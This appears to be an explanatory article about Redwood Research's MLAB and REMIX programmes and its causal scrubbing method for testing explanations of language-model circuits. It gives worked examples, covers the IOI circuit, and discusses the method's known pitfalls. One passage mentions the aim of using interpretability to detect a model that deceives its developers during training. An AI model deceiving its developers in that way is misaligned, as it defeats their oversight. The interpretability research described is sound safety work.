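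The group with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin give this as 17 per cent, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15 per cent. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for less than an hour's work. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions.

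Shen and Tamkin attribute the difference largely to how many errors participants ran into and had to fix. The typical participant without AI ran into three, while the typical participant with AI ran into one. The gap on the quiz was also widest for questions about debugging. The explanation is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it because the researchers varied access to the assistant, not the number of errors.

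Some errors teach participants little about the subject they are studying. In the last pilot of Shen and Tamkin's study, only 60 per cent of the participants without AI finished in time, and several had got stuck on Python syntax unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main study. Shlegeris had noticed the same problem among beginners at App Academy. A good teaching assistant would fix a broken software installation straight away but let a participant struggle for a while with a missing attention mask.

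The trial is less informative about pair programming, because nobody in it had a human partner. Shen and Tamkin suggest that future work compare AI help with pair programming. The result will probably depend on how the pair works. Someone who has to explain each line to a partner is likely to notice what they don't understand, but watching a faster partner type may teach them as little as pasting in AI-written code.

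There are other reasons not to apply the result directly to MLAB. The participants took the quiz immediately, so it didn't measure what they would remember a month later. They received a flat $150 and were told to finish as fast as they could, and they had no particular need to know Trio. People who give up three weeks to study machine learning have a much stronger reason to pay attention, with or without an AI assistant.

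### Whether it still pays

When MLAB ran, a participant who wanted to avoid writing GPT-2 would have had to find somebody else's code, but an AI system can now write it on request. The closest current equivalent to MLAB's second week is Stanford CS336, a course in which students build and train a language model with very little starter code. The staff expect them to write at least ten times as much code as in other classes. *CS336 Assignment 1 (basics)* (2026) acknowledges that AI can complete many parts of the assignments without help.

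Students may ask an AI system general questions about concepts or look up how a PyTorch function works, but they may not use it to write any part of an assignment. The ban covers autocomplete tools that suggest the next few lines. Students who use an AI agent must give it a file of instructions. Stanford CS336's *AI Agent Guidelines for CS336 at Stanford* (2026) tells the agent to act as a teaching assistant, not a "solution generator". Stanford CS336 (2025) had already prohibited students from using chatbots to solve the problems directly, and its staff had found that autocomplete made it much harder to engage with the material.

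Shen and Tamkin's screen recordings give some support to this policy. Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the people who had the assistant into six groups by how they used it.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
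| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

CS336 permits the approach in the third row and bans the last three. It also bans the first, which had the highest average, but that average comes from only two people, far too few to justify changing a policy. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions.

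Participants who typed out the assistant's code took longer than those who pasted it in, but their quiz scores were not notably different. The benefit of building GPT-2 by hand seems to come from working out what each line should be, so someone who copies the code from a tutorial or book probably misses most of that benefit.

A finished model is also weaker evidence of skill than it used to be. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site that doesn't enforce AI restrictions, and linked them to contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Yao argues that programmers who use AI in place of practice and those who use it in addition to practice can produce the same work while having learned very different amounts. The data are consistent with the idea that supervised qualifying rounds separate the two groups, but the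 study is observational, so it can't establish that using AI caused the difference.

People who study alone can set themselves a similar test. The programmer who wrote *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 34b* (2026) had spent over a year working through a book on language models. He describes building and training one from his notes, without looking at the book or his earlier code. He also switched from PyTorch to JAX, another software library, so that he couldn't reproduce the old version from memory.

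A sceptic could still ask why anyone should practise a job that a machine can do. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. About 37 per cent described such work, and some said they had picked up new skills along the way. These are self-reports, and Shen and Tamkin's quiz shows why they need checking. But they make it hard to argue that everyone should learn to program by hand first. For a developer who only needs a working feature, rebuilding GPT-2 may well be a poor use of ten hours.

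The case is much stronger for the people MLAB wanted to train. Interpretability researchers study the inside of the model, so they can't leave understanding attention heads to someone else and still judge whether an explanation of one is any good. Choudhuri also argues that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so someone else has to find the mistakes. Debugging was the skill that suffered most in the trial. The exercise takes a few days at most for someone who can already program.

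Getting people to do the work without AI may be the harder problem. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 per cent still did in the second, after explicit warnings. Those participants had little reason to care about learning. Stanford's students presumably have more, but CS336 still relies heavily on an honour code for work that students do on their own computers. MLAB's format would make cheating harder, since two people share a screen all day with teaching assistants in the room.

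## Causal scrubbing, Redwood's test for explanations of a model

MLAB participants could quickly check their own GPT-2 for mistakes by comparing it with OpenAI's, but someone who proposes an explanation of how GPT-2 works has no correct answer to compare it with. It's fairly easy to notice a pattern in a few attention heads and come up with a plausible account of what they do, but other researchers then need some way to tell whether it is true.

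Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* pointed out in 2022 that researchers mostly invented a new check for each explanation of a model. To test its belief about where GPT-2 stores certain facts, one team altered the neurons involved and watched whether the model behaved as if a different fact were true. Anthropic gave six lines of evidence for its claims about one kind of attention head. These checks may all have been reasonable, but a reader had to study the model, the behaviour and the check before deciding how much to trust the explanation.

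This would have been a particular problem at REMIX, where Redwood wanted many newcomers to propose explanations at the same time. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the same work by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, encouraged readers who wanted to try the method to apply to REMIX.

Redwood hoped for something like property-based testing in software. For example, a programmer can state that a sorting program's output should always be in order, and a computer then tries thousands of random lists to find one that breaks the rule. Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a model in a similar way. If the explanation is right, many of the numbers inside the model should be interchangeable, so a program swaps them and measures how much worse the model gets.

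### Writing down an explanation

The method needs an explanation in the form of a diagram. A computational graph shows each step of a calculation as a node, with arrows from the steps whose results it uses. Redwood Research defined a hypothesis as three things:

- a graph of the model's own calculation, G, which researchers may redraw in any way that leaves its output unchanged on every input in the dataset;
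- a simpler graph, I (for interpretation), of what the model supposedly calculates;
- a mapping, c, that pairs every node in I with a different node in G. If an arrow joins two nodes in I, an arrow must also join their partners in G.

Such a hypothesis implies that the parts of G with no counterpart in I don't matter for the behaviour being explained, which is usually low loss on some dataset.

In Redwood's introductory example, a model takes in three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A of the model calculates whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D calculates whether at least one of the two is. Under this hypothesis, the third number and another part, C, don't matter.

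The mapping only specifies which inputs should be interchangeable for A. For example, A's result on (5, 6, 7) should be able to replace its result on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. The mapping doesn't specify how A stores its answer, which could be a single number or a pattern spread over hundreds.

### The algorithm

Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis permits, all in the same run:

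1. Pick a random input from the dataset as the reference, and keep its correct answer for scoring.
2. Start at the output of G and look at the nodes that feed into it.
3. If one of these nodes has a partner in I, pick a random input that gives the partner the same value as the reference does. This becomes the reference for that branch. Then do the same with the nodes that feed into this one, and so on back to the model's inputs.
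4. For the nodes that have no partner in I, pick one random input from the whole dataset and use their values on that.
5. Work forwards again, calculating each node from this mixture of values, and compare the final output with the correct answer from step 1.
6. Repeat many times and average the losses. The result is the scrubbed loss.

Suppose the reference is (5, 6, 7). The answer at D is yes, so the program can pick any input with a yes at D, such as (8, 0, 4). It now has to match (8, 0, 4) at A and B. The first number is above 3 and the second isn't, so it might use (9, 2, 1) for A and (1, 2, 6) for B. In the original run, A and B both gave D a yes, and now only A does. If the hypothesis is right, the output should still be about as good.

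A single run can be an odd mixture of many different inputs, up to 51 in one of Redwood's own tests. The method can also be slow, because it follows every path through the graph separately and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the graph.

Researchers had more often disabled a part of a model by setting its output to zero or to its average, but the part may never produce those values in normal use. If a part always outputs either −1 or 1, its average may be 0, and the effect of a 0 on later layers is unpredictable. Causal scrubbing instead replaces the part's output with its output on another input. This keeps the values realistic and breaks only their connection with the correct answer. A claim that the part "doesn't matter" should mean that breaking this connection doesn't affect the model's performance.

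### Loss recovered, with an example

To turn the scrubbed loss into a score, Redwood compared it with the loss of the intact model and with a randomised loss, which comes from shuffling the model's outputs among the inputs:

loss recovered = (randomised loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (randomised loss − original loss)

A hypothesis whose swaps do no harm scores 100 per cent. One whose swaps are as bad as shuffling scores 0.

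Suppose a model's input is two independent bits, x1 and x2, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its output is x1 + 0.2 × (x2 − 0.5), which is also the correct answer, so the original loss, measured as squared error, is 0.

| x1 | x2 | Output and correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 |

Suppose someone claims that only x1 matters. For the reference (1, 1), the program may then run the model on (1, 1) or (1, 0). The first gives 1.1, which is correct, and the second gives 0.9, with a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04. The average squared error is 0.02, and it is the same for the other three references.

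If the claim is that only x2 matters, the program may run the model on (1, 1) or (0, 1). The second gives 0.1 instead of 1.1, a squared error of 1, so the average squared error is 0.5. Shuffling everything adds the two kinds of error, for a total of 0.52.

| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Both bits matter | 0 | 100% |
| Only x1 matters | 0.02 | 96% |
| Only x2 matters | 0.50 | 4% |
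| Neither matters | 0.52 | 0% |

The claim that only x1 matters is false, but it scores 96 per cent because ignoring x2 adds little error on average. The claim may be good enough as a rough account of the model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what x2 does.

### A classifier of balanced parentheses

Redwood first tried the method on a model it thought it already understood, a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. The model has three layers, each with two attention heads. "(())()" is balanced, while "())(" isn't, because its third character closes a parenthesis that was never opened. On random sequences the model was right 99.99 per cent of the time, with a loss of 0.0003, compared with a randomised loss of 4.30.

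A sequence is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and its nesting depth never goes below zero. Redwood's researchers believed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 checked the count and head 2.1 checked the depth. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.) They then noticed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 also reacted to sequences that start with a closing parenthesis, such as ")(", and added this to the hypothesis.

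| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check the count, head 2.1 checks the depth | 0.52 | 88% |
| As above, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check the first parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% |
| Adds how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from head 0.0 | 0.53 | 88% |
| Adds instead that head 2.1 uses a separate depth check at each position | 0.97 | 77% |
| As above, with a more accurate account of how head 0.0 measures depth | 0.68 | 84% |
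| Both additions, with the more accurate account | 1.22 | 72% |

The second hypothesis scored higher than the first because it was more accurate, but most of the later ones scored lower because they were more specific. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, so its mistakes lower the score more. Redwood Research judged its claims "reasonably, but not completely, accurate".

The 72 per cent figure is hard to judge. Only 26 per cent of the sequences were balanced, and a program that ignored its input and always gave a 26 per cent chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57, which is 87 per cent recovered on Redwood's scale. The scale gives such high scores because the original model is extremely confident, and shuffling its answers makes it confidently wrong much of the time.

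The final hypothesis still captured some of the model's behaviour, since with its swaps in place the model classified 82 per cent of sequences correctly, compared with 74 per cent for always answering "unbalanced". But the percentage of loss recovered doesn't mean much without a comparison. When the researchers fed heads 1.0 and 2.0 random information instead of what they were supposed to get from head 0.0, the loss recovered only fell from 88 to 84 per cent.

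### Induction heads

Redwood's other published test involved induction heads, which help a language model continue a sequence that has already appeared in the text. The model splits the surname "Dursley" into the tokens " D", "urs" and "ley". If a passage has mentioned Mr. Dursley and now reads "Mrs. Durs", the obvious next token is "ley".

In the standard account, a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of the first "ley" also contains the information that "urs" came before it. At the second "urs", an induction head in the next layer uses this information to match its query to the key at the first "ley". It then copies the value from there, which raises the probability of "ley".

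The model in *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* had two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward layers. Redwood used passages ending in tokens for which induction tends to be helpful. Replacing the output of the two induction heads with their output on other passages raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and Redwood measured every hypothesis against this gap of 0.053. A score of 0 per cent here means that the induction heads contribute nothing, so these scores cannot be compared directly with those for the parentheses.

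The first hypothesis was that the induction heads' queries and values depended only on the token at each position, and their keys only on the head that copies the previous token. This hypothesis recovered 35 per cent of the loss, with a scrubbed loss of about 0.194. Redwood then revised it several times.

| Hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
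| 1. Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leaves four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Treats three of those heads as if they only looked at the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. Adds special cases for the head that copies the previous token | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

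The combined score in each row is within two points of the product of the other three scores, so modest errors in each part compound into a large overall error.

The third hypothesis has the highest score, but Redwood wasn't satisfied with it because it exempts four heads from most of the test without explaining what they do. The fourth scores lower but explains more. It treats three of those heads, which mostly attend to earlier copies of the current token, as if they attended only to the token itself. The fifth accounts for some oddities of the remaining head, such as skipping the apostrophe in "I've" and attending to "I".

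These results support the standard account as a description of one thing induction heads do, but not as a full explanation of how they do it in this model. The scores didn't surprise Redwood. Some of the Anthropic researchers who had described induction heads guessed the simple version's score roughly correctly when Redwood asked, so they evidently hadn't considered that version complete.

### The IOI circuit

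Both of these models were very small. In 2022, Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues made the best-known attempt to explain a behaviour of an ordinary language model, GPT-2 small. Their work also inspired causal scrubbing. They studied how the model completes "Bob and Alice went to the store and Alice gave an apple to" with "Bob". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because Bob, who receives the apple, is the indirect object.

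They described a circuit, a set of model parts that carry out one behaviour, and gave each part a role. It contained 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. Together, the heads seem to find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

At the second "Alice", duplicate token heads and induction heads detect that the name has appeared before. The induction heads rely on previous token heads, as in the Dursley example. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, Alice) pass this information to the end of the sentence. The name mover heads there would otherwise copy either name, but the information steers them away from "Alice", so they copy "Bob". The two remaining groups are backup name movers, which take over if someone disables the main ones, and negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely.

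The researchers used this account to predict a mistake. If the model picks the name that occurs only once, repeating Bob's name as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Bob had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. They acknowledged that they could have found this mistake by experimenting without the circuit, but with it, one of them needed only about an hour.

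Their early tests also show why the choice of replacement values matters. When they disabled heads by replacing each head's output with its average over many IOI sentences, the duplicate token heads and induction heads hardly seemed to matter. The average still carried the information that some name was repeated, though not which one, and this was enough to help the rest of the circuit.

Later, at Redwood, one of the researchers applied causal scrubbing to the circuit and reported the results in a comment on the team's post about lessons from the project. The test measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Bob" minus its score for "Alice" before softmax. The difference was about 3.7 in the intact model, which makes "Bob" roughly 40 times as probable as "Alice".

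In the first experiment, the researcher scrubbed the attention heads outside the circuit but not the feed-forward layers along the circuit's paths. The logit difference fell to 1.85, about 50 per cent of the original, which made "Bob" only about six times as probable as "Alice". The second, stricter experiment preserved only direct interactions between the heads in the circuit. The logit difference fell to 0.83, about 22 per cent of the original, which made "Bob" little more than twice as probable.

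The first experiment is the fairer test of the published circuit, because Wang and colleagues hadn't tried to explain the feed-forward layers. Even so, about half of the model's preference for the right name depended on something the circuit left out. The results also varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points, so the scrubbed model probably preferred "Alice" in a fair number of them. Although the explanation was very incomplete, it had predicted a real weakness in the model.

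The backup name movers are an example of a more general pattern. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disable one layer of attention heads in a large language model, a later layer often appears to compensate. A head can therefore look unimportant when removed, even though the intact model relies on it.

### Why a high score can mislead

If a hypothesis is correct, the swaps are harmless, so a large drop in performance is evidence against it. The absence of a large drop doesn't prove the hypothesis, because the swaps can also be harmless when it is false.

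The easiest way for a hypothesis to get a high score is to be vague. For the parenthesis model, Redwood started with the hypothesis that the output depends on whether the sequence is balanced. This scores 100 per cent but explains nothing about how the model works. Judging a hypothesis therefore requires considering how detailed it is as well as its score, and there is no agreed way to measure detail.

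In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on small calculations whose answers they already knew. The method often worked well. In one test, a program added four digits in a fixed order, and they tried all 24 possible hypotheses about that order. The correct ones had a scrubbed loss of 0, and the loss rose as the hypotheses got more steps wrong.

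In another test, a false hypothesis scored 100 per cent because errors cancelled out. The task was to add up a list of numbers, the last of which was always 1 or −1. The program added 2 to the correct sum, so it was always wrong by 2. The hypothesis was that it ignored the last number. A quarter of the swaps changed that number from 1 to −1, which reduced the error to 0. Another quarter changed it from −1 to 1, which raised the error to 4. The rest left the error at 2, so the average error was still 2.

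*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* notes that looking at individual inputs would have exposed this problem at once. Redwood researchers told the team that they had also started looking at individual inputs. Cancellation is more likely when a model performs badly, because the swaps have more room to improve its performance.

Scheurer and colleagues also warned that the method can't distinguish two procedures that always give the same result, such as two ways of sorting a list. A reply to *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* pointed out that this is true only when the hypothesis treats the whole procedure as a single node. If the hypothesis breaks the procedure into several steps, scrubbing can show that the model uses a different procedure.

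Redwood's appendix has a more extreme example of a false hypothesis that does well. A model is asked to guess a bit that it can't predict. In easy rounds a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, and in hard rounds a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model can always say "I don't know" for 0 points. It guesses in easy rounds and declines in hard ones, for an average of 0.25 points.

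Now suppose someone claims that the model gives the correct answer in hard rounds. To test this, the program looks for other inputs that match the correct answer, and half the time it finds an easy round in which the model guessed that answer. It then replaces "I don't know" with that guess. The average rises to about 2.6 points because the program, following the hypothesis, used the correct answer to choose the replacements.

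The choice of inputs also affects the score. In the example with two bits, suppose the dataset contained only (0, 0) and (1, 1). Any input with the same x2 would then have the same x1, so the claim that only x2 matters would score 100 per cent instead of 4, even though the model was the same. Redwood Research acknowledged that causal scrubbing can't separate two features that always occur together in the data. It also can't test a claim about a rare combination if the dataset has no second example to swap in.

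Finally, the result can depend on how someone draws the graph. For example, a model that should always output 0 might instead output 1 or −1 at random, with a squared error of 1. A researcher can redraw the output as the sum of two identical halves without changing the model. If the hypothesis lets the program take the halves from different inputs, they cancel out half the time and the average error drops to 0.5. Redwood limited this problem by using the same random input for all the unimportant nodes that feed into the same node, but unimportant nodes that feed into different nodes can still get different inputs.

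As a remedy, Redwood proposed letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis to change its score. If an addition changed the score a lot, the original hypothesis had left out something important. This would catch the false claim about hard rounds, but Redwood hadn't worked out what to do when the adversary's graph was incompatible with the original one.

### What became of the method

Researchers disagreed from the start about how much a low score should count against an explanation. One early commenter liked the idea but worried that its standard for a legitimate circuit was too strict. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* argued instead that if a hypothesis is true, the swaps it permits shouldn't do any harm.

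That is true of the hypothesis as formally written, but researchers often mean something looser, for example that a circuit produces most of the model's behavior on typical sentences. The IOI circuit fails the strict version but may well satisfy a looser one. It is hard to say how loose the claim can get before it stops being useful, and measuring the loss recovered doesn't answer that question.

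In a later review posted under Redwood Research's article, Shlegeris wrote that he still considered the measure by far the most reasonable one available. He also thought few people had built on it. It was moderately annoying to implement, it made people's explanations look bad, and the field wasn't very interested in checking whether explanations were faithful to the model. The low scores contributed to Redwood's decision to stop this kind of research. Another commenter thought he was being slightly too pessimistic and listed several uses on tiny models, including an explanation of modular arithmetic that had held up quite well.

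The method also inspired ACDC, according to one of ACDC's developers. ACDC, which Conmy helped develop, finds circuits automatically by searching for the parts of a model that matter for a task, whereas causal scrubbing mainly tests a hypothesis that somebody already has.

Researchers have been slower to agree on a common standard of evidence. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, found that most studies still used ad hoc evaluations. The same year, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to six published circuits, checking how well each circuit preserved the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour was confined to it, and whether it contained unnecessary parts. It found that removing 20 per cent of the connections made little difference for two of the circuits. Causal scrubbing isn't designed to detect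 unnecessary parts, because including one just means making fewer swaps.

By 2025–26, causal scrubbing seems to have become one of several ways to test explanations by swapping values, and not an especially popular one. *ScrubID*, a recent tool for auditing circuits, is designed to support it, but the published results use only activation patching, a simpler method that replaces chosen values and measures the effect. This is weak evidence about the whole field, but it fits Shlegeris's remark about the work causal scrubbing involves.

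The closest alternative is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present in *Causal Abstraction* as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Like causal scrubbing, it pairs a model with a simpler graph and swaps values between inputs. But it includes swaps that should change the output, and checks whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Causal scrubbing only makes swaps that shouldn't hurt the model's performance, and usually measures the average loss.

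The difference matters in the example of the program that always adds 2. Under the false hypothesis, changing the last number from 1 to −1 should leave the output unchanged. In fact the output falls by 2, so comparing outputs directly would catch the error that the average loss misses. One researcher who compared the two approaches thought they might still accept and reject mostly the same hypotheses in practice, though he was unsure how often they would disagree.

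## REMIX, a month of interpretability research by a large group

Causal scrubbing gave Redwood a single test for almost any explanation of a model. With REMIX, it hoped to use this test in a much larger research effort than its own staff could manage. It planned to bring 30 to 50 people to Berkeley, where small groups would investigate different behaviours of language models at the same time.

Nadeau and colleagues explained that Redwood had previously expected research by so many people to be unreliable, because the field had no clear standard of evidence. They thought causal scrubbing would make everyone's work much quicker to review, even though it can only reject explanations.

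### What Redwood hoped to gain

Redwood had studied only a few behaviours in detail, so it didn't know how far its findings applied to other tasks or models. It also thought each new behaviour might bring a surprise, as indirect object identification (IOI) had. In the example sentence, which begins "Bob and Alice", the first "Alice" is the third word. One head can pass on the information that the repeated name is at position 3, and a later head can use this to avoid copying from there. Redwood called such information a pointer, the programmers' term for a value that records where something is stored.

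Redwood also wanted to learn how good the existing techniques were, and to collect examples that would help it build software to support or automate the research. It might hire people who did valuable work. It thought a "huge collaborative alignment project" might be useful one day, and wanted to practise running one.

REMIX's connection with dangerous AI was indirect. Participants would mostly study GPT-2 small, which was tiny even by the standards of 2022. Redwood hoped that mature interpretability techniques could eventually distinguish between two models that behave equally helpfully throughout training, one for the right reasons and the other because it is deceiving its developers. Testing their behaviour on the training data can't tell them apart, so researchers would have to examine their internal workings.

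### Shlegeris's doubts

Shlegeris guessed that the research would be worth the money REMIX cost, and probably the organisers' time. But he saw strong reasons for scepticism, since it is unusual to make progress by putting a large group to work together. The organisers therefore went ahead partly for "more boring" reasons, such as training people and gaining experience with large projects.

His main worry about the research was that Redwood had picked behaviours it expected to be easy to explain. He called this "streetlight interpretability", after the habit of searching only where it is easiest to look. Redwood had also tried to find out how a model chooses between "is" and "was", and its preliminary results pointed to a huge number of small effects. Shlegeris guessed that this was more typical of language models than IOI.

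An invented example shows why that would be a problem. Suppose a model's score for "was" is 2 points higher than its score for "is" before softmax, which makes "was" about seven times as probable. If four attention heads contribute 0.5 points each, a researcher can describe all four. But if 200 parts contribute 0.01 points each, a researcher who studies 20 of them has explained only 0.2 of the 2 points, enough to make "was" about 1.2 times as probable as "is".

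Shlegeris still found new examples of the easy kind useful, but thought it plausible that their value would decline after about ten more projects. REMIX could have reached that number in a month, since 30 to 50 people working in threes would form 10 to 17 groups. This mattered little for training, but it weakened the case for running such a large programme for its results.

### Getting in

Redwood set an application deadline of 8 November 2022, less than two weeks after announcing REMIX, and then extended it to 13 November. Applicants filled in a form, took programming tests and had an interview. They needed to be comfortable with linear algebra, basic Python and at least one common array library. An organiser said that REMIX, unlike MLAB, expected familiarity with PyTorch. Anyone who didn't understand transformers would have to build one beforehand.

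Applicants didn't need experience in interpretability. Redwood was looking for "rigorous curiosity", by which it meant a drive to consider all the ways a model might be doing something and to narrow them down by experiment. It particularly welcomed people who had done empirical research in other subjects, such as economics, biology or physics. This was sensible, because the work consists largely of designing experiments, and a biologist who is used to asking what else could have caused a result may be better at that than a stronger programmer.

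MLAB had preferred people committed to alignment or effective altruism. Redwood didn't repeat that preference in the REMIX announcement, and said people could apply even if they had no interest in the movement or weren't sure they wanted a career in alignment. One likely reason is that participants would be doing research from the second week, so Redwood could benefit from their work even if they never worked on alignment again.

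Redwood offered to pay for housing, travel and participants' time. It didn't state the rate in the announcement, but promised to explain the terms before anyone had to commit. Because participants would be paid researchers, those from abroad would need the right to work in the United States, and Redwood couldn't guarantee that it would sponsor their visas. It was more optimistic about foreign students at American universities, and suggested that some exceptional applicants might join later or work remotely.

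REMIX required a stay of at least a month, and Redwood preferred people who could stay longer. One reader with a junior software job complained that this made REMIX practically impossible for many people with ordinary jobs. Another replied that several of his employers would have had no problem with a sabbatical. Employers may differ on this, but a month around the turn of the year suits students much better than most employees.

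### The training week

Nadeau and colleagues gave an approximate schedule for the first week, which was to follow MLAB's format.

On Monday, participants would learn to use Redwood's software for taking a model's calculations apart and rearranging them. They would extract the output of individual attention heads and change values inside the model to see what happened. They would also study virtual attention heads, which are pairs of heads acting in sequence. For example, if a head in the first layer copies information from the first token to the second with a weight of 0.8, and a head in the next layer copies from the second to the third with a weight of 0.5, then along this path the two act like a single head that copies from the first token to the third with a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Someone who looked only at the second head would see it attending to the second token and could miss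 that the information came from the first.

On Tuesday, participants would use the software to reproduce known results about induction heads in a small language model. On Wednesday, they would apply causal scrubbing to the same model. Redwood's first explanation of these heads had scored poorly, so this was a good exercise for people about to propose their own.

On Thursday, participants were to reproduce some of Redwood's causal scrubbing results on the balanced-parentheses classifier, and on Friday, some of the IOI results on GPT-2 small. GPT-2 small is far larger than the classifier, so participants would finish the week with a problem of roughly the size they would face in their own research.

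Redwood already had results to check these exercises against, but from the second week participants would be studying behaviours that nobody had explained.

### How the research was supposed to work

Participants didn't need to arrive with a research plan. One organiser told prospective applicants that, by default, Redwood staff would direct the research. Groups would explore a behaviour, propose an explanation, test it with causal scrubbing and revise it.

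Shlegeris mentioned completing acronyms as another behaviour that follows a simple algorithm. Suppose a group wants to know why GPT-2 small continues "Chief Executive Officer (C" with "E". It finds a head that attends to "Executive" and guesses that the head passes on only the word's first letter. To test this, the group can replace the head's output with the output it gives on another phrase whose second word starts with E, such as "Royal Engineering Office". If the model then does worse, the head was probably also passing on something else, perhaps the word's position, and the group has to refine its explanation.

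A Redwood researcher described the work as a repeated cycle of forming a vague idea, testing it and finding it "kind of right but also kind of wrong". The researcher also warned that careless testing can lead people to reject an idea that is correct but incomplete. Newcomers using a test as strict as causal scrubbing were particularly at risk, since they had little experience to help them decide whether to refine or drop an idea after a low score.

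Participants could explore a model with any technique they liked, but Redwood planned to require causal scrubbing for all serious research submitted to its internal review. Participants would also spend part of their time presenting their findings and criticising each other's. Redwood considered setting up a wiki for observations about particular parts of a model, which would have been useful because most groups would be studying the same model. For example, a group that found an interesting head in its acronym circuit would want to know if another group had already seen that head doing something else.

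Redwood wanted some participants to act as team leaders and give day-to-day advice. They would arrive early to learn the tools and research directions, and stay for about two months. In its announcement, Redwood didn't ask for earlier interpretability experience, even from team leaders, so some leaders could have been advising people who had started only a few weeks after them.

### Who came and what they produced

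Redwood hasn't published how many people took part. In their 2023 assessment of Redwood, the anonymous critics wrote that it had brought in 30 to 50 "junior staff". The announcement gave the same range, so the critics may have just repeated the planned number.

If everyone stayed for four weeks and spent three of them on research, as planned, REMIX produced between 90 and 150 weeks of research, about as much as one person could do in two or three years. That should have been enough to explain several behaviours or show why they were hard to explain.

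It is difficult to find out what REMIX produced. Redwood Research writes on its page about the programme that it ran "for the first time" in the winter of 2022–23, but the rest of the page is mostly the original announcement, including the hope that the programme will produce useful research. Redwood lists no projects there and doesn't mention whether anyone's explanation passed review.

ACDC, the program that searches for circuits automatically, is one published project with a clear connection to REMIX. In its acknowledgements, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes Redwood's support through REMIX as essential to the work and thanks Oliver Hayman for working on an earlier prototype during the programme. It also thanks several other people for discussions and early tools, and three other organisations for computing power. REMIX therefore deserves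 some of the credit, but the acknowledgements don't show how much of the work took place during that month.

ACDC fits Redwood's hope that more examples would help automate the research. Searching for circuits by hand is slow even in GPT-2 small. Each of its 12 layers has 12 heads, and a head can pass information to any head in a later layer, which makes 9,504 possible connections between pairs of heads. Spending five minutes on each would take 792 hours, or about 20 working weeks, without counting the feed-forward layers. A researcher with only a month to explain a behaviour therefore has reason to automate the search.

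REMIX's materials evidently also helped with at least one study of causal scrubbing's weaknesses. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* thanks Redwood for access to those materials, its causal scrubbing software and computing resources, though this doesn't make the paper a REMIX project.

Neither case shows whether a large group of newcomers can produce reliable explanations. To settle this, Redwood would need to report how many explanations the groups submitted, how they scored, how many passed the review and whether those held up when someone else examined them. Redwood has published no list of failures, though even that would have been useful. If most groups had found that the behaviour they studied depended on hundreds of small effects, for example, this would have been good evidence for Shlegeris's view of what language models are mostly doing.

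### The complaint about mentorship

The critics claimed that many REMIX projects failed in predictable and avoidable ways because participants didn't get enough guidance from experienced researchers. They based this on private conversations and named no projects, so outsiders can't check whether the critics heard about most of the groups or only a few unhappy ones.

The staffing numbers make the claim plausible. The critics counted 10 researchers at Redwood in March 2023, including people on trial contracts. If Redwood had a similar number during REMIX, each would have had three to five participants to supervise, even with all of them setting aside their own work to help. The researchers were also fairly new to interpretability, since Redwood had taken it up only about a year earlier.

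The failures may also have had causes other than poor mentorship. Redwood's own staff had struggled to get high scores from causal scrubbing on much smaller models, and a group could easily have chosen a behaviour with no simple explanation. An experienced mentor might have steered the group towards a behaviour that was easier to explain, which would have raised the success rate but made the streetlight problem worse.

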